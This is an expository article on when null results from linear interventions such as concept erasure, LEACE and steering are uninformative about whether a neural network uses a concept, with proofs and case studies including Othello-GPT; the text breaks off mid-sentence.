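# When a null result from a linear intervention on a neural network is uninformative

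## What a linear intervention tests, and why its two outcomes differ

A linear intervention tests whether a neural network uses a concept, such as the part of speech of a word or the sentiment of a film review. The researcher finds the part of the network's internal state from which a linear classifier can read the concept, edits that part while the network is running, and watches the output. A changed output is good evidence that the network uses the concept. An unchanged output is much weaker evidence that it does not, because the later layers are non-linear and can use information in the edited state that a linear classifier cannot detect.

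### Representations and layers

A network computes its output in steps called layers. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, write this as a chain of functions. The first turns the input $x$ into a vector of numbers $h_1$, each following layer computes $h_{\ell+1} = f_\ell(h_\ell)$, and the last gives a probability for every possible output. The vector at each layer is the network's representation of the input there. A language model has one such vector at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). BERT-base, a language model that fills in masked words and was used in many of the early experiments, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each token's vector.

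If every $f_\ell$ were linear, interventions would be easy to interpret because the composition of the layers would also be linear. Pushing a representation along some direction would then shift the output scores by the same amount whatever else the representation contained. Real layers are nonlinear in several places. ReLU, a common activation function inside layers, computes $\max(0, z)$ and so turns every negative number into zero, which means that changing $z$ from −3 to −1 does not affect its output. Attention, which moves information between tokens, weights each token by an exponential function of how well it matches the current one, and an edit can change both the weights and the vectors they multiply. Normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its own size, so enlarging one component shrinks the others.

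Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, add each layer's output to a running vector (the residual stream) instead of replacing the vector. Any information that one layer doesn't change therefore stays available to later layers.

### Encoding a concept and using it

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, $w \cdot h + b$, and predicts the concept from the sum's sign. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and leave the network unchanged. If the probe does well on new examples, the representation encodes the concept in a linearly readable form.

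A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) starts from this gap and cites two earlier findings. Hewitt and Liang had shown that probes can beat chance even on labels that are linguistically meaningless noise, and Ravichander and colleagues had found that networks encode linguistic properties their task never required. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap as one between the formation of a representation (the path from input to $h$) and its use (the path from $h$ to output). A probe tests only the first path. Testing the second requires changing $h$ and looking at the output.

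Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses part of speech to predict words by removing that information from its representation. They reasoned that if BERT uses part of speech, removing it should make the predictions worse. Where removal has little or no effect, one can argue that the property contributes little to how the network solves the task. This second claim is the contrapositive of the first, so the inference from a null result depends on the assumption that removing a concept the network uses always affects the output.

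### Three ways to edit a representation

A probe's weight vector $w$ gives one direction in the space of representations, but a probe could usually read the concept from other directions too. Iterative nullspace projection, the method that Elazar and colleagues used, trains a probe, removes its direction from the representations, and trains a new probe on what is left. It repeats this until no probe does clearly better than always guessing the most common label. The removed directions span the concept subspace, $R$, whose size varies widely between concepts. In BERT, the procedure removed 22 of the 768 directions for the ends of phrases and 738 for grammatical dependency labels.

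Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, use the subspace to split each representation into two parts, $h = h_R + h_N$. Here $h_R$ is the projection of $h$ on the concept subspace and $h_N$ is the remainder, at right angles to it. The linear interventions then take one line each:

- Erase: $h' = h_N$.
- Flip: $h' = h_N - \alpha h_R$; or swap: $h' = h_N + h^{*}_R$, where $h^{*}$ comes from an input with another value of the concept.
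- Add a vector: $h' = h + \alpha v$.

The positive number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Ravfogel and colleagues reverse the sign only along those directions of $R$ where $h$ lies on the wrong side of the probe's boundary, so that every probe predicts the value they want. Erasure removes the concept's value from the representation, while counterfactual edits, such as a flip or swap, make the representation encode a different value. Steering adds a vector during the forward pass (the computation from input to output). A study may combine these interventions. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which examines whether language models encode which of two events causes the other, both projects out a subspace and swaps the component along it.

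The vector $v$ in the last line need not be the weight vector of a probe. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that steering vectors and probe weights are different mathematical objects, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Under a change of coordinates by an invertible matrix $A$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, while probe weights $w$ become $A^{-\top}w$.

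A small example shows why this matters for erasure. Let $h = (c + n,\; n)$, where $c$ is the concept, +1 or −1, and $n$ is an unrelated quantity. The probe $w = (1, -1)$ recovers $c$ perfectly, but changing the concept in the input moves $h$ along $(1, 0)$. Projecting out the probe's direction gives $h' = (n + c/2,\; n + c/2)$, so half of the concept remains in each coordinate. A second probe trained on $h'$ could detect what remains, but removing it would also remove $n$.

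An intervention needs a control because removing any directions can change behaviour. Elazar and colleagues compare each erasure with the removal of the same number of randomly chosen directions. A null result means that the intervention changes behaviour no more than the control does.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers usually look in a linear subspace because of the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues popularised it in 2022 as the claim that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The hypothesis has a strong version, that networks represent all their features this way, and a weak version, that they represent some of them this way.

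If a concept occupies a linear subspace, researchers can find it with a classifier that takes little compute to train and is too simple to learn a complicated task by itself. They can then separate the concept from everything else with one projection. Researchers have reported linear representations of sentiment, grammatical gender, the latitude and longitude of places, and many other concepts.

Lee and colleagues collect evidence that contradicts the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral, and one recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric layers. A circle still lies in a plane, and Yao and colleagues note that a two-dimensional linear subspace can encode what no single direction can. But Sutter and colleagues see no prior reason why a network that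 computes non-linear functions should encode information linearly at all.

The weak version is safe but doesn't help a researcher tell whether a given concept is one of the "some". Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis can be tested only for a specific model, layer, concept and dataset, and they object to studies that rely on evidence from other settings. For instance, the theoretical results they review apply only to the last layer of a network, while experimenters mostly find the clearest linear structure and the most effective interventions in the middle layers.

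### Where the inference from a null result can break

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded in 2021 that a positive result shows that the feature causally affects the model's behaviour, but that negative results "should be interpreted more cautiously". They explained why under the heading "Linear Analysis of a Non-linear Network". They had found their concept subspaces with linear classifiers, but most components of BERT are non-linear, and later layers may transform an edited representation in a way that their method cannot analyse.

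The caution can be made exact. Suppose the network does use the concept. For the edit to show up in the measured behaviour, four further conditions must hold:

1. The edited subspace contains everything about the concept that the later layers can read from the representation.
2. No other copy of the concept, at another token or in another component, reaches the output.
3. The later layers pass the change on, without cancelling or flattening it.
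4. The behavioural measure registers the change that arrives.

When all four conditions hold, an unchanged output means that the network does not use the concept at that layer. When it is not known whether they all hold, either the network does not use the concept or some condition failed, and the output alone does not show which. Even if the linear representation hypothesis were true of the concept, it would help establish only the first of the four conditions.

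A positive result depends on none of the four. If the edit moves the output further than the control does, that shows directly that later layers respond to something in the edited subspace. It doesn't show whether that something is the concept itself or only correlated with it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes spurious features that pass causal tests, so a positive result can also mislead.

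All of this assumes that the edit worked as described. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited code that was meant to switch off single attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, in the small language model GPT-2. The code acted after the layer had mixed the heads' outputs. Its measured effects had almost no correlation with those of a corrected version (r = 0.057), and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads had none in common. A manipulation check, which tests whether the edit changed the encoding as intended, guards against such errors.

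**An incomplete subspace.** Elazar and colleagues warn that their erasure removes only linearly encoded information. Suppose a representation contains two independent numbers, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the concept is their product. No straight line separates the concept's two values, and a logistic-regression probe with enough data learns weights of zero. But the next layer can compute the concept with ReLUs, because $ab = |a + b| - 1$ and $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. If a network stores a concept both along a direction and in such a product, linear erasure would remove only the first copy.

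A badly chosen label can also lead to the wrong subspace. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello told black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". Or the subspace may have too few dimensions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) recommends trying a larger subspace next after a null result at the layer where probes do best. In BAGEL, a model that handles images and text, the larger subspace had no selective effect either. The paper attributes this to the information being entangled with the model's general capacity rather than absent.

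Removing something a network uses may not change its output if the network has another copy. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from the philosophy of causation in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Either rock alone would have broken it, so removing one throw at a time makes neither seem to matter. Networks also contain backup components, which take over only when the primary one fails. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports frequent false negatives from removing single features of a language model, partly because the model uses the same information at more than one token.

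Something similar happens after erasure. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers still recovered most of it, losing only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. We can't tell from this recovery alone where the information came from. Later layers may have rebuilt it from non-linear traces in the edited vectors, or taken it from BERT's special marker tokens, which the erasure had skipped.

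It is uncertain how common full redundancy is. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated the two-rocks case in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so removing any one of them should measurably reduce the effect. He also leaves open how far the argument applies to projections that erase a concept from a whole layer. An edit to every token at a layer is less likely to miss a copy than an edit to one token or one component.

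An edit to a network can produce a real change in the next layer that a later layer then cancels. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. His survival depends on his ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder, but his survival does not depend on the boulder, because he would have lived without it. Saturation produces the same effect more simply. If two neurons can each drive a third close to its maximum, switching one of them off barely changes the third's activation.

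A linear intervention can lose its entire effect at a nonlinearity. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which a steering vector matched one of the model's features but pointed the opposite way, because the matching procedure had ignored its sign. Steering therefore pushed into the region that the final ReLU sets to zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0.

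An intervention can change a network's output probabilities without changing its accuracy. In Huang's tests, GPT-2 small got 0.0% of arithmetic questions right and 99.5% of items in a word-copying task. An accuracy of zero cannot fall, whatever one does to the network. When accuracy is near 100%, an edit can make the correct answer much less probable without changing the network's top answer. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, a continuous measure that could still change in both tasks.

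Test inputs can also hide an effect. In "The officers that love the skaters are nice", both nouns are plural, so a network that wrongly placed the verb inside the relative clause would still choose "are". Ravfogel and colleagues expected no change on such sentences and found no significant one, although the intervention did shift the same model's verb choices when the two nouns differed in number.

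## What linear erasure provably removes and what it leaves

Iterative nullspace projection searches for a concept subspace one probe at a time. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaces this search with a formula. The paper derives the exact condition under which a representation is linearly guarded and the smallest edit that satisfies it. The condition depends only on the average representation of each class, so a concept can survive the edit in anything that averages don't capture.

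### Equal class means

Take a set of inputs, each with a label $z$ for its value of the concept, and average the representations $h$ of all inputs that share a label. Belrose and colleagues proved that the concept is linearly guarded exactly when these class means are all equal. An equivalent condition is that every coordinate of $h$ has zero covariance with the label. One line connects the two. If $z_j$ is 1 for inputs of class $j$ and 0 for all others, then

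$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_i, z_j) = P(z_j = 1)\,\big(E[h_i \mid z_j = 1] - E[h_i]\big),$$

which is zero only when the class mean equals the overall mean.

The proof that equal means are enough rests on Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Let a linear probe compute scores $Bh + k$, and let $L$ be a loss that is convex in those scores. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. If every class has the mean $\mu$, then

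$$E[L(Bh + k,\, z)] \;\ge\; E_z\big[L(B\,E[h \mid z] + k,\, z)\big] \;=\; E_z\big[L(B\mu + k,\, z)\big].$$

The first step applies Jensen's inequality within each class, and the second uses the fact that the class means are equal. The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives every input the same scores. Therefore, no linear probe can have a lower loss than the best constant guess.

Conversely, if any class mean differs from the overall mean $\mu$, a linear probe can learn something about the concept. Under cross-entropy, the best constant guess gives each class its overall frequency. At that guess, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for class $j$ is $P(z_j = 1)(\mu - E[h \mid z_j = 1])$. This is nonzero for any class whose mean differs from $\mu$, so a small change in the weights lowers the loss.

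### The LEACE formula

Suppose an edit has the form $Ah + k$. The covariance between the edited representation and the label is $A\Sigma_{hz}$, where $\Sigma_{hz}$ is the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of $h$ and the labels. The edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when $A\Sigma_{hz} = 0$. Many matrices satisfy this, including the one that sets everything to zero. LEACE is the choice that moves the representations least, in mean squared distance:

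$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu).$$

- $\mu$ is the mean of all the representations.
- $W = (\Sigma_{hh}^{1/2})^{+}$ is the whitening matrix, where $\Sigma_{hh}$ is the covariance matrix of $h$ and $^{+}$ marks a pseudoinverse. Whitening rescales the representation so that all directions in which it varies have equal variance.
- $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{hz}$, the directions in which the whitened representation covaries with the label.
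- $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening.

The formula is simpler when the concept has two values and $\Sigma_{hh}$ is invertible. Let $s$ be the difference between the two class means and let $w = \Sigma_{hh}^{-1}s$, which points along the weights of a least-squares probe. Then

$$r(h) = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot s}\, s.$$

LEACE measures the concept with the probe's weights but subtracts it along the difference between the means. In the previous section's example, $h = (c + n,\; n)$, projecting out the probe's direction, $(1, -1)$, left half of the concept in each coordinate. LEACE instead uses $(1, -1)$ to measure $c$ and subtracts $c$ along $(1, 0)$. The result is $(n, n)$, which contains none of the concept and keeps $n$ intact.

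LEACE also removes far fewer directions than iterative nullspace projection. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, Belrose and colleagues needed to remove 17 dimensions with LEACE. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

### A false null that passes the usual checks

Equal means are a weak condition. Take the earlier example in which the concept is the product of two independent numbers, $z = ab$. The representation $h = (a, b)$ has four equally likely values:

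| $a$ | $b$ | $z = ab$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The mean of $h$ is $(0, 0)$ for both $z = +1$ and $z = -1$, so the covariance with the label is zero, the projection $P$ is zero, and LEACE returns $h$ unchanged. Yet one layer with two ReLU units computes the last column, which gives $z$ every time.

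A researcher who found no linear encoding would probably not attempt an erasure, so we add a third coordinate, $c$, which equals $z$ on 90% of inputs whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, and which has a weight of zero in the next layer. The class means are now $(0, 0, 0.8)$ and $(0, 0, -0.8)$. The three coordinates are uncorrelated, so LEACE removes only the third and turns $(a, b, c)$ into $(a, b, 0)$. The edit lowers the accuracy of a logistic-regression probe from 90% to 50% but does not change the network's output on any input.

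The network's output depends only on $z$, so it would be wrong to conclude from this null result that the network doesn't use $z$. Yet the result looks clean by the usual standards. The concept was linearly readable, and the manipulation check confirms that it no longer is. The control makes the null look even stronger, because a random direction nearly always has some component along $a$ or $b$, so removing it changes the output. Flipping $c$, or swapping in its value from another input, would give the same misleading null result.

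A trained network might use a coordinate like $c$ for a prediction at another token, or might carry it in the residual stream only as a by-product. The example proves that the error is possible, but not that it is common.

### Can a network use what a linear probe cannot find?

Elazar and colleagues restrict amnesic probing to properties that a probe can predict. They write that if a probe's accuracy is no better than random, "the information cannot be used by the model". The pair $(a, b)$ is a counterexample to this claim when the probe is linear.

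The remark would be correct for a sufficiently powerful probe. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition of information that makes the difference precise. Choose a family $V$ of allowed predictors. Let $H_V(z)$ be the lowest average cross-entropy that a member of $V$ can reach without seeing $h$, and let $H_V(z \mid h)$ be the lowest it can reach when it sees $h$. The usable information is the difference:

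$$I_V(h \to z) = H_V(z) - H_V(z \mid h).$$

If $V$ contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information, which no later computation can increase (the data processing inequality). That would justify the remark, because if $h$ had no mutual information with the concept, no layer that receives only $h$ could recover the concept. The inequality fails when $V$ contains only linear predictors. In the example, $(a, b)$ has 0 bits of linearly usable information about $z$, while $|a + b|$, one layer later, has 1 bit.

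Xu and colleagues compare this to encryption. An encrypted message has the same Shannon information as the plain text, but a reader can't do much with it before decrypting it. Belrose and colleagues accordingly qualify their own version of the claim. They write that a network can't use a guarded concept, at least if the family of probes is expressive enough relative to the network. Linear probes don't meet that condition when even one ReLU layer follows the edit.

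Amnesic probing results are mixed on whether later layers recover erased information. With the words unmasked, later layers of BERT recovered most of the part-of-speech information after an early erasure. But when the words to be predicted were masked and part of speech was erased from the second layer, the later layers rebuilt little that a linear probe could find. Probes on those layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common tag.

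### What a probe at chance does not test

After an erasure, researchers usually train a new probe and check that it performs at chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check succeeds by construction on the data used to fit LEACE. The formula makes the class means equal on that data, so a logistic-regression probe has nothing to learn from it. A probe on new data tests whether the erasure generalises. Neither check tests for non-linear encoding, or for a concept that remains linearly readable within a subgroup of the inputs.

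The $ab$ example is a case of the subgroup problem. The concept equals $b$ on inputs with $a = +1$ and $-b$ on inputs with $a = -1$. A linear probe trained on either group alone would be perfect, but the two relationships cancel when the groups are pooled. A layer of ReLU units can apply a different linear function to each group, because each unit is linear on the inputs that activate it and zero on the rest.

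He and colleagues prove that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable whenever the concept is correlated with something the eraser preserves. Let $y$ be a second two-valued label that is correlated with $z$, such as whether a person is a nurse or a surgeon when the concept is gender. Suppose that the erased representation had the same mean for both genders within each profession. Call these means $m_0$ and $m_1$. The overall mean for a gender would then be

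$$E[h' \mid z] = m_0 + P(y = 1 \mid z)\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

Suppose the two genders have the same mean representation, $m_y$, within each profession $y$. Because $P(y = 1 \mid z)$ differs between the genders, their overall means can be equal only if $m_0 = m_1$, and then the representation has no linear signal for profession. An eraser that equalises the overall means and keeps the profession signal must therefore leave the genders with different means in at least one profession.

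The experimental results match the proof. After applying LEACE, He and colleagues found conditional leakage in all four vision models they tested on 85 pairs of celebrity-photo attributes. In chest X-rays, they could still detect whether a patient had a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis. These tests measured what information a newly trained classifier could recover, not whether any existing network used that information.

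*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses better checks, training separate linear probes within each task class and a small non-linear network on the edited representation. Even a non-linear probe at chance does not prove erasure. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), small neural networks performed at chance on a representation from which a support vector machine with a non-linear kernel recovered the concept with about 80% accuracy. After a further step reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so the concept had been present and the networks had merely been hard to train.

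Complete erasure requires the whole distribution of representations, not just its mean, to be the same for every value of the concept. Non-linear erasers are designed to achieve this, but Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no general method can do so without damaging other information. They note that, in the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

### Classifiers placed after the erasure

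Even a linear classifier's predictions can sometimes reveal a concept that was linearly erased from its input. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) consider a representation with a two-valued concept, such as gender, erased. They train a log-linear classifier (linear scores followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities) to predict something else from it, such as profession, and ask whether the predicted labels reveal the concept. Earlier work, including amnesic probing, had assumed that they could not because the classifier's scores are linear.

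If gender is guarded in a representation, the profession that a two-label classifier predicts from it provably can't reveal gender, under a restriction on the probes. Each probe may output only two probabilities, $\delta$ and $1 - \delta$, depending on which side of a plane the representation lies. If the predicted profession did reveal gender, a second probe could guess gender from it, and the classifier and second probe together would act as a single probe of the permitted kind. This would contradict guardedness, which means that no such probe can predict gender from the representation.

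The restriction is substantial, because equal means don't guarantee guardedness against these two-valued probes. In the $ab$ example, a straight line can separate the point $(+1, -1)$ from the other three. If a classifier labels this point 1 and the others 0, an observer can use its output to guess $z$ correctly 75% of the time, although LEACE would find nothing to remove. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, because the theorem concerns convex losses and accuracy is not convex.

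A second result by Ravfogel and colleagues directly concerns accuracy. Suppose the concept's two values are equally common and no linear classifier predicts the concept better than guessing by as much as $\varepsilon$. Then for any two-label linear classifier, the differences between the two groups in how often it assigns each label add up to at most $4\varepsilon$. In the $ab$ example, the advantage over guessing is 0.25 and the differences add up to 1, so the bound cannot be tightened.

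With more than two labels, the guarantee fails altogether. The counterexample places four clusters in the four quadrants of a plane, as the $ab$ example does, and uses four labels with weight vectors $(1, 1)$, $(-1, 1)$, $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The label with the highest score identifies the quadrant, and the quadrant determines $z$. All four scores are linear and have the same average for both values of $z$, but choosing the highest score is a non-linear step.

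Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on short biographies, using representations from BERT's final layer. They removed gender with a linear method until log-linear probes were at most 2 percentage points more accurate than guessing the majority gender. They then trained classifiers whose labels would leak as much information about gender as possible. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all of it. But these classifiers predicted only gender. Two-label classifiers trained to tell pairs of professions apart leaked much less information about gender than two-label classifiers trained to leak it.

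That difference matters for null results because an intervention leaves the later layers frozen. A frozen layer can use what remains of a concept only if its weights already read that information before the edit. Using the same collection of biographies, Belrose and colleagues measured how much a profession classifier's success rate differed between men and women in the same profession. The gap was 0.198 originally, 0.084 after LEACE, and 0.158 after they refitted the classifier to the erased representations. What a newly trained classifier recovers from a representation can therefore overstate what a frozen network gets from it.

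### When everything after the edit is linear

A null result is strong when only linear steps separate the edit from the measured output. Let the output be $o = Mh + m$, where $M$ is a fixed matrix and $m$ a fixed vector. For a two-valued concept, LEACE subtracts some multiple of $s$, the difference between the class means, from each representation. Write this multiple as $t(h)$. The output then changes by $-t(h)\,Ms$. If the concept was linearly readable, $t(h)$ is not zero on every input, so an output that never changes implies $Ms = 0$. But in the unedited network,

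$$E[o \mid z = 1] - E[o \mid z = 0] = M\big(E[h \mid z = 1] - E[h \mid z = 0]\big) = Ms.$$

The null result therefore shows that the average output was already the same for both values of the concept. Any copy of the concept that remains in $h$ doesn't affect this conclusion, because the average output of a linear map depends only on the mean of its input.

Equal average scores across a concept's values show that the network does not use the concept only if the test inputs have the same mix of other features for each value. Suppose plural subjects raise a score by 1, but the test sentences with plural subjects are also longer, which lowers it by 1. The average scores for singular and plural subjects would then be equal even though the network uses grammatical number.

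When the remainder of the network is linear, the first and third conditions from the previous section are met. The edit removes everything that could affect the average output, and nothing later can flatten the change, because a linear map responds to an edit in the same way whatever else the representation contains. The fourth condition then requires the behavioural measure to be linear too, such as the average difference between two words' scores. The identity of the highest-scoring word is not a linear measure, as the four quadrants show.

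In a transformer, this rule covers little more than an edit to the output of the last layer. After that layer, many models apply a normalisation step, and then the unembedding matrix gives each word in the vocabulary a score. No attention remains to bring in a copy of the erased information from another token, so the second condition also holds.

One null result from Elazar and colleagues comes close to this case. They erased information about where phrases begin, and then about where they end, from BERT's final representations. Word-prediction accuracy went from 94.00% to 94.21% after the first erasure and 94.32% after the second, and the distribution over words shifted no more than under the random control. This is fairly good evidence that BERT's last step doesn't use phrase boundaries. Earlier layers may still have used them, which is the explanation Elazar and colleagues suggest.

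### The argument that architecture makes features linear

The $ab$ example would matter less if transformers seldom held a concept in that form. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the architecture pushes features towards linear encodings. Transformers pass information through linear maps, such as the unembedding matrix and the pair of matrices in each attention head that determines what the head copies from one token to another. The paper argues that any feature that later components decode through such a map must occupy the same subspace in every context.

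The theorem is sound but assumes most of what it would need to prove. It applies to "communicable" features, defined as those whose value in every context is given by a linear function of the map's output. If $w$ is the combined weights of the map and that function, two contexts with the same feature value must have the same $w \cdot h$, so their $h$ vectors can differ only at right angles to $w$. A feature that a linear function can decode therefore has a direction, which is nearly the definition of linear decoding. The theorem doesn't establish whether the features that a network uses in its middle layers are communicable in this sense.

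Information can also pass through a linear map without being linearly decodable. An invertible matrix preserves $a$ and $b$, so the next non-linear layer can still compute their product.

A second part of the argument concerns capacity. A model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 words but only 4,000 dimensions, so the words' output vectors must share directions. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the best arrangement builds each word's vector from a smaller set of reusable feature directions. This is plausible for the last layer, whose scores are linear. But the proof compares that arrangement only with giving each word its own direction, not with non-linear encodings in earlier layers.

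Their main experiment on this point supports linearity only where the readout is linear. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small non-linear network in place of the linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. The linear probe also succeeded in some training runs, where the model had arranged the numbers in a circle. A non-linear readout therefore allows a linear solution but doesn't require one. In an ordinary transformer, the layers after a middle representation also form a non-linear readout of it. The runs where the probe had low accuracy are a counterexample, in a trained network, to the idea that a network uses only what a linear probe can find.

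Their tests on language models found considerable linear structure. They compared the activations for a class word such as "France" with those for descriptions that don't name it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". On four datasets, between 86.0% and 97.6% of the attention heads in Llama 3 8B matched the class word more closely with descriptions of its own class than with others. For emotions, however, a probe trained only on the class words classified 53.5% of sentences correctly at the best single head, while the model's own answers were right 68.4% of the time. The information behind this gap could still be linear but spread over several heads.

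Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may not extend to features that work through non-linear gating, such as the part of attention that decides which tokens to attend to. This exception is large because an attention score is a sum of products, each multiplying a number computed from one token by a number computed from another. If $a$ is at one token and $b$ at the other, attention can compute $ab$ directly.

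If a concept must eventually become linear to affect the output, erasing it at every layer is more likely to work than erasing it once. In the $ab$ example, a second erasure after the ReLU layer would remove $|a + b|$ and change the output. Belrose and colleagues call this procedure concept scrubbing, and they found that scrubbing part of speech made language models much worse at predicting text. Scrubbing can still miss a concept that a network computes and uses within a single layer, if that layer combines the concept with something else before passing on the result.

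## Small networks in which the encoding could be worked out

Researchers can judge a failed linear test only when they know how the network encodes the concept. They have worked this out for a handful of networks, most of them small and trained on artificial tasks. In some, the linear test failed because the encoding was non-linear. In others, it failed because the researchers had first looked for the wrong variable, and the encoding turned out to be linear.

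### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has 8 layers and 512 numbers in each token's vector. It receives only the list of moves so far ("A4", "H6" and so on) and is trained to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

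Li and colleagues tested whether the network keeps track of the board by training probes to label every square black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer of ReLUs got only 1.7% wrong. They concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

They then used the non-linear probe to edit the network. For a chosen square, they adjusted the representation by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc, and they repeated this at each later layer. If the network uses the board, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the altered board. Scored against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked even for boards that no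 legal game could produce.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, instead of black or white. A linear probe with these labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly. With the colour labels, a linear probe classified 75.0% correctly and a non-linear probe 98.7%.

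The linear directions also worked for editing. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the representation at each layer. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the non-linear edit did. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc from the board and cut the errors from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the non-linear edit.

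The colour probes failed because a disc's colour is the product of two variables. Let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let $m$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". The disc's colour is then $z = tm$, where +1 means black. This has the same form as the $ab$ example, so most of the difference between black and white cancels over a whole game. A linear probe trained only on positions with black to move should read colour almost perfectly.

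The colour probe's 75% accuracy is also close to what a probe could score without any information about colour. About 53% of the squares are empty, and the network encodes emptiness linearly. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would score $53 + 47/2 = 76.5\%$. The linear probes may therefore have extracted almost no information about colour.

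If a researcher had run a linear erasure using the colour labels, it would have removed little that the network uses, and the legal-move predictions would probably have survived. The researcher could reasonably have concluded from this null result that the network does not use absolute colour, but would have been wrong to conclude that it does not keep track of the discs.

A linear probe can fail where a non-linear one succeeds because the label is the wrong variable, as happened in Othello-GPT, so this combination of results doesn't establish that the encoding is non-linear. Nanda and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment about a neuron in a physics model whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. The neuron could be described as representing distance non-linearly or squared distance linearly. If the model is computing gravity, squared distance may be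 the more natural variable.

A null result caused by a non-linear encoding calls for a different kind of edit, while one caused by choosing the wrong variable calls for the same edit with a different label. In Othello-GPT, some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which was separate evidence for the new label.

Even with the right label, an edit at too few layers can fail. Nanda and colleagues had to intervene on enough layers to change the predictions. In an example from Li and colleagues, the network restored a flipped disc in the layer right after the edit, and stopped doing so only when they repeated the edit at later layers. They explain that later layers also take in board information that the edit did not change. Nanda and colleagues suggest the same explanation, and also that the network may repair its own computation after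 an intervention. Either way, a single edit along the correct direction could have produced a false negative.

### Recurrent networks that store position as magnitude

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which changing the labels was not enough. The researchers trained gated recurrent units, which read a sequence one token at a time and have a single vector as their only memory. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. The vector at the end of the reading phase is the only link between input and output, so there can't be another copy of the tokens elsewhere.

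They first hypothesized that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace. To test this, they learned a rotation of the vector and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then replaced the coordinates for some positions with those from another sequence and checked whether the network produced exactly the expected mixture of the two sequences. Next, they hypothesized that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens instead of single tokens. This would suit the task because the network receives its own last output as input, so it could look up the pair that begins with that token and output the second token.

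Neither worked in the smallest networks, although those networks repeated 95–97% of sequences perfectly. What did work was an edit based on magnitude:

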